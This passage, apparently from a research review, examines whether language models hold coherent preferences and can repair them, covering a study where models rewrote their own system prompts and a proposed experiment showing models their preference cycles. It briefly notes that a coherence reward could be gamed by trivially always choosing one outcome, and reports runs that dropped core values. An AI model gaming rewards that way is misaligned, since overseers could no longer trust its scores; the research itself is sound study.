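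Asking a model for prices exposes inconsistencies that asking it to choose can miss. If a model thinks a traveller would pay up to $500 for one flight and $420 for another, it should also say that an $80 difference in price would make the two equally attractive. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large disagreements between the answers that no single set of dollar values could explain. The models were judging what a user wants rather than stating their own preferences, but the pattern resembles people's preference reversals between bets.

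### Models that rewrite their own prompts

None of these experiments let a model change itself, but there is some evidence about whether models would choose to. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank possible futures in which one of their own preferences had been reversed. The larger models were more averse to such futures when the preference was strong, as Bales would expect of a system choosing its successor. But a model could break most cycles by reversing a weak preference between nearly equal options, and it should be much less averse to that.

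Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could write a draft, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt or reject it. It could also declare convergence, meaning it saw no need for further changes. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was told to make itself happier, and three in which it was told to make itself better, for 54 runs in total. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions.

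The last column of the table comes from a later check on the runs aimed at improvement. A model answered the same question under an old prompt and under its replacement, then judged the two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs that ended in convergence | Drafts rejected | New prompt better / old better / no clear difference |
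|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Both Claude models declared convergence every time, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of its other runs continue to 101 versions, and the model was still reporting improvements at the end. It kept making changes such as replacing "adaptive" with "dynamic", and it could not reliably tell the new answers from the old ones in any of the 20 comparisons.

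Gemini-3 Pro came closer to the cycling that would most damage the argument for self-repair. In one of the happiness runs, it adopted a series of characters, each criticising the one before. The Weaver took pride in tying threads together. The Gardener replied that a tapestry is dead and cannot grow. The Resonator thought gardening was too much work, and the Prism found resonating too heavy. The same characters returned every four or five versions. An agent that finds a new fault in every position, including those it has abandoned, can reflect indefinitely. But the model was choosing ways to describe itself, so this is only an analogy for a cycle among preferences.

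The values the models wrote down were more stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, from the first version onwards. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped the vocabulary of at least one core value. One Claude Sonnet run cut its prompt to eight words and so left out helpfulness. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model, which suggests that the models were mostly writing down values they already had from training.

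A model that declares convergence might be stopping long before it has examined all its preferences. The models judged their drafts by single conversations, and none considered that a difference between drafts might be due to chance. There were only three runs for each model and goal, so the exact rates could easily change with more runs.

The experiment leaves the argument for self-repair largely untested. The models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, stayed the same throughout. Nobody introduced an incoherence or checked for one, so the models had no particular fault to find. And when a prompt includes "be honest", the response shows what the model wrote about itself, which may differ from how it behaves. An experimenter could run Ajayi's ladders before and after the rewriting to see whether a model that has declared convergence has become any more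 coherent.

### Who chooses the repair

Methods for removing contradictions from a language model's answers differ in how much they leave to the model. In the program that Salla and colleagues built, separate logic software checks the answers and finds a small group that cannot all be true. The language model then proposes a revision, which the program accepts only if it removes the contradiction. If several revisions would work, the program chooses between them using a rule, set by its designers, that favours earlier answers. The model therefore contributes to the repair, but it neither detects the contradiction nor sets the standard for resolving it. Detection seems to be the harder part for the models, since checking alone raised the share of consistent question sets by 30 to 35 percentage points, and adding repairs raised it by another 5 to 10.

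Qiu and colleagues study a procedure that redraws a model's answers one at a time and needs no logic software. The designers choose coherence as the goal, but the patterns the model learned from its original training text determine which coherent set of answers the procedure produces. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is a good way to find accurate answers, because those patterns carry information about the world. But a preference cycle such as the ornament owner's has no accurate answer, and the procedure would presumably favour whichever ranking looked most typical of what people write.

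Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can give the designer complete control. Buchanan and Foster chose several levels of risk aversion and trained a model to match each one, which it did closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias decreased. In both cases the final preferences came from outside the model, so the results show that people can repair or replace a model's preferences, but are little evidence of what the model would have chosen for itself.

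Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their coherence scores as a reward in training. This would reward the model for having values that fit together, whatever those values were. But if training rewarded only strict monotonicity, a model could get a perfect score by always choosing the ladder's outcome, regardless of the steps. This is similar to the agent that becomes coherent by being indifferent to everything. Training would also need to reward the model for detecting improvements.

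### Showing a model its own cycle

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers show a language model a cycle in its own preferences and let it decide what to change. People have taken such tests. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, most participants changed their choices when they saw that they had violated transitivity. A version for models would have to meet Grace's four conditions: the model must be able to detect the problem, stand to lose from it, care about the loss and be able to change.

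1. **Find real cycles.** Ask about each pair many times, in both orders and with several wordings, and keep only the cycles that appear every time. Let the model say that it has no preference. If it does, apply the small-improvement test.
2. **Show the model its answers.** Describe the three preferences without calling them a mistake. Let the model reverse any of them, replace one with a tie or a gap, keep all three but refuse certain trades, or do nothing.
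3. **Check for obedience.** Show other copies of the model a consistent set of preferences and invite them to reconsider in the same words. If these copies change their answers just as often, the model is probably responding to the invitation and not to the cycle.
4. **Give the model a way to change.** Some copies could write a lasting note to themselves or edit their system prompts. Others could choose examples for their own fine-tuning, which would change their weights.
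5. **Test the change later.** Ask about the same options in new conversations with different wording, and offer real trades. Compare copies that can read the note with copies that can't. If only the first group has become consistent, the repair depends on the note.
6. **Vary the stakes.** Change how often the model meets a trader, how much it loses each time and how much a repair costs. If the fourth premise is right, repairs should become more common as the expected loss rises above the cost.

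Choosing the stakes would be hard, because Zhou and Ackerman's results show that a model may not work for an outcome even if it ranks that outcome highly. The experimenter would first need to find something the model will work or give up other goods to obtain, and then use that as the stakes in the trades.

The same experiment could measure path dependence. Suppose 300 copies of a model, all with the same cycle among A, B and C, each reverse one preference. If they chose at random, about 100 would reverse each one. If 280 reversed the same preference, the model would probably have some reason or bias that favoured that repair. Experimenters could then change the order in which the copies saw the three preferences. If the favoured repair changed too, the bias came from the presentation. They could also test whether repeated repairs end in coherence by giving each copy several overlapping cycles,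 letting it make repairs until it stopped, and recording whether it returned to any preference it had given up.
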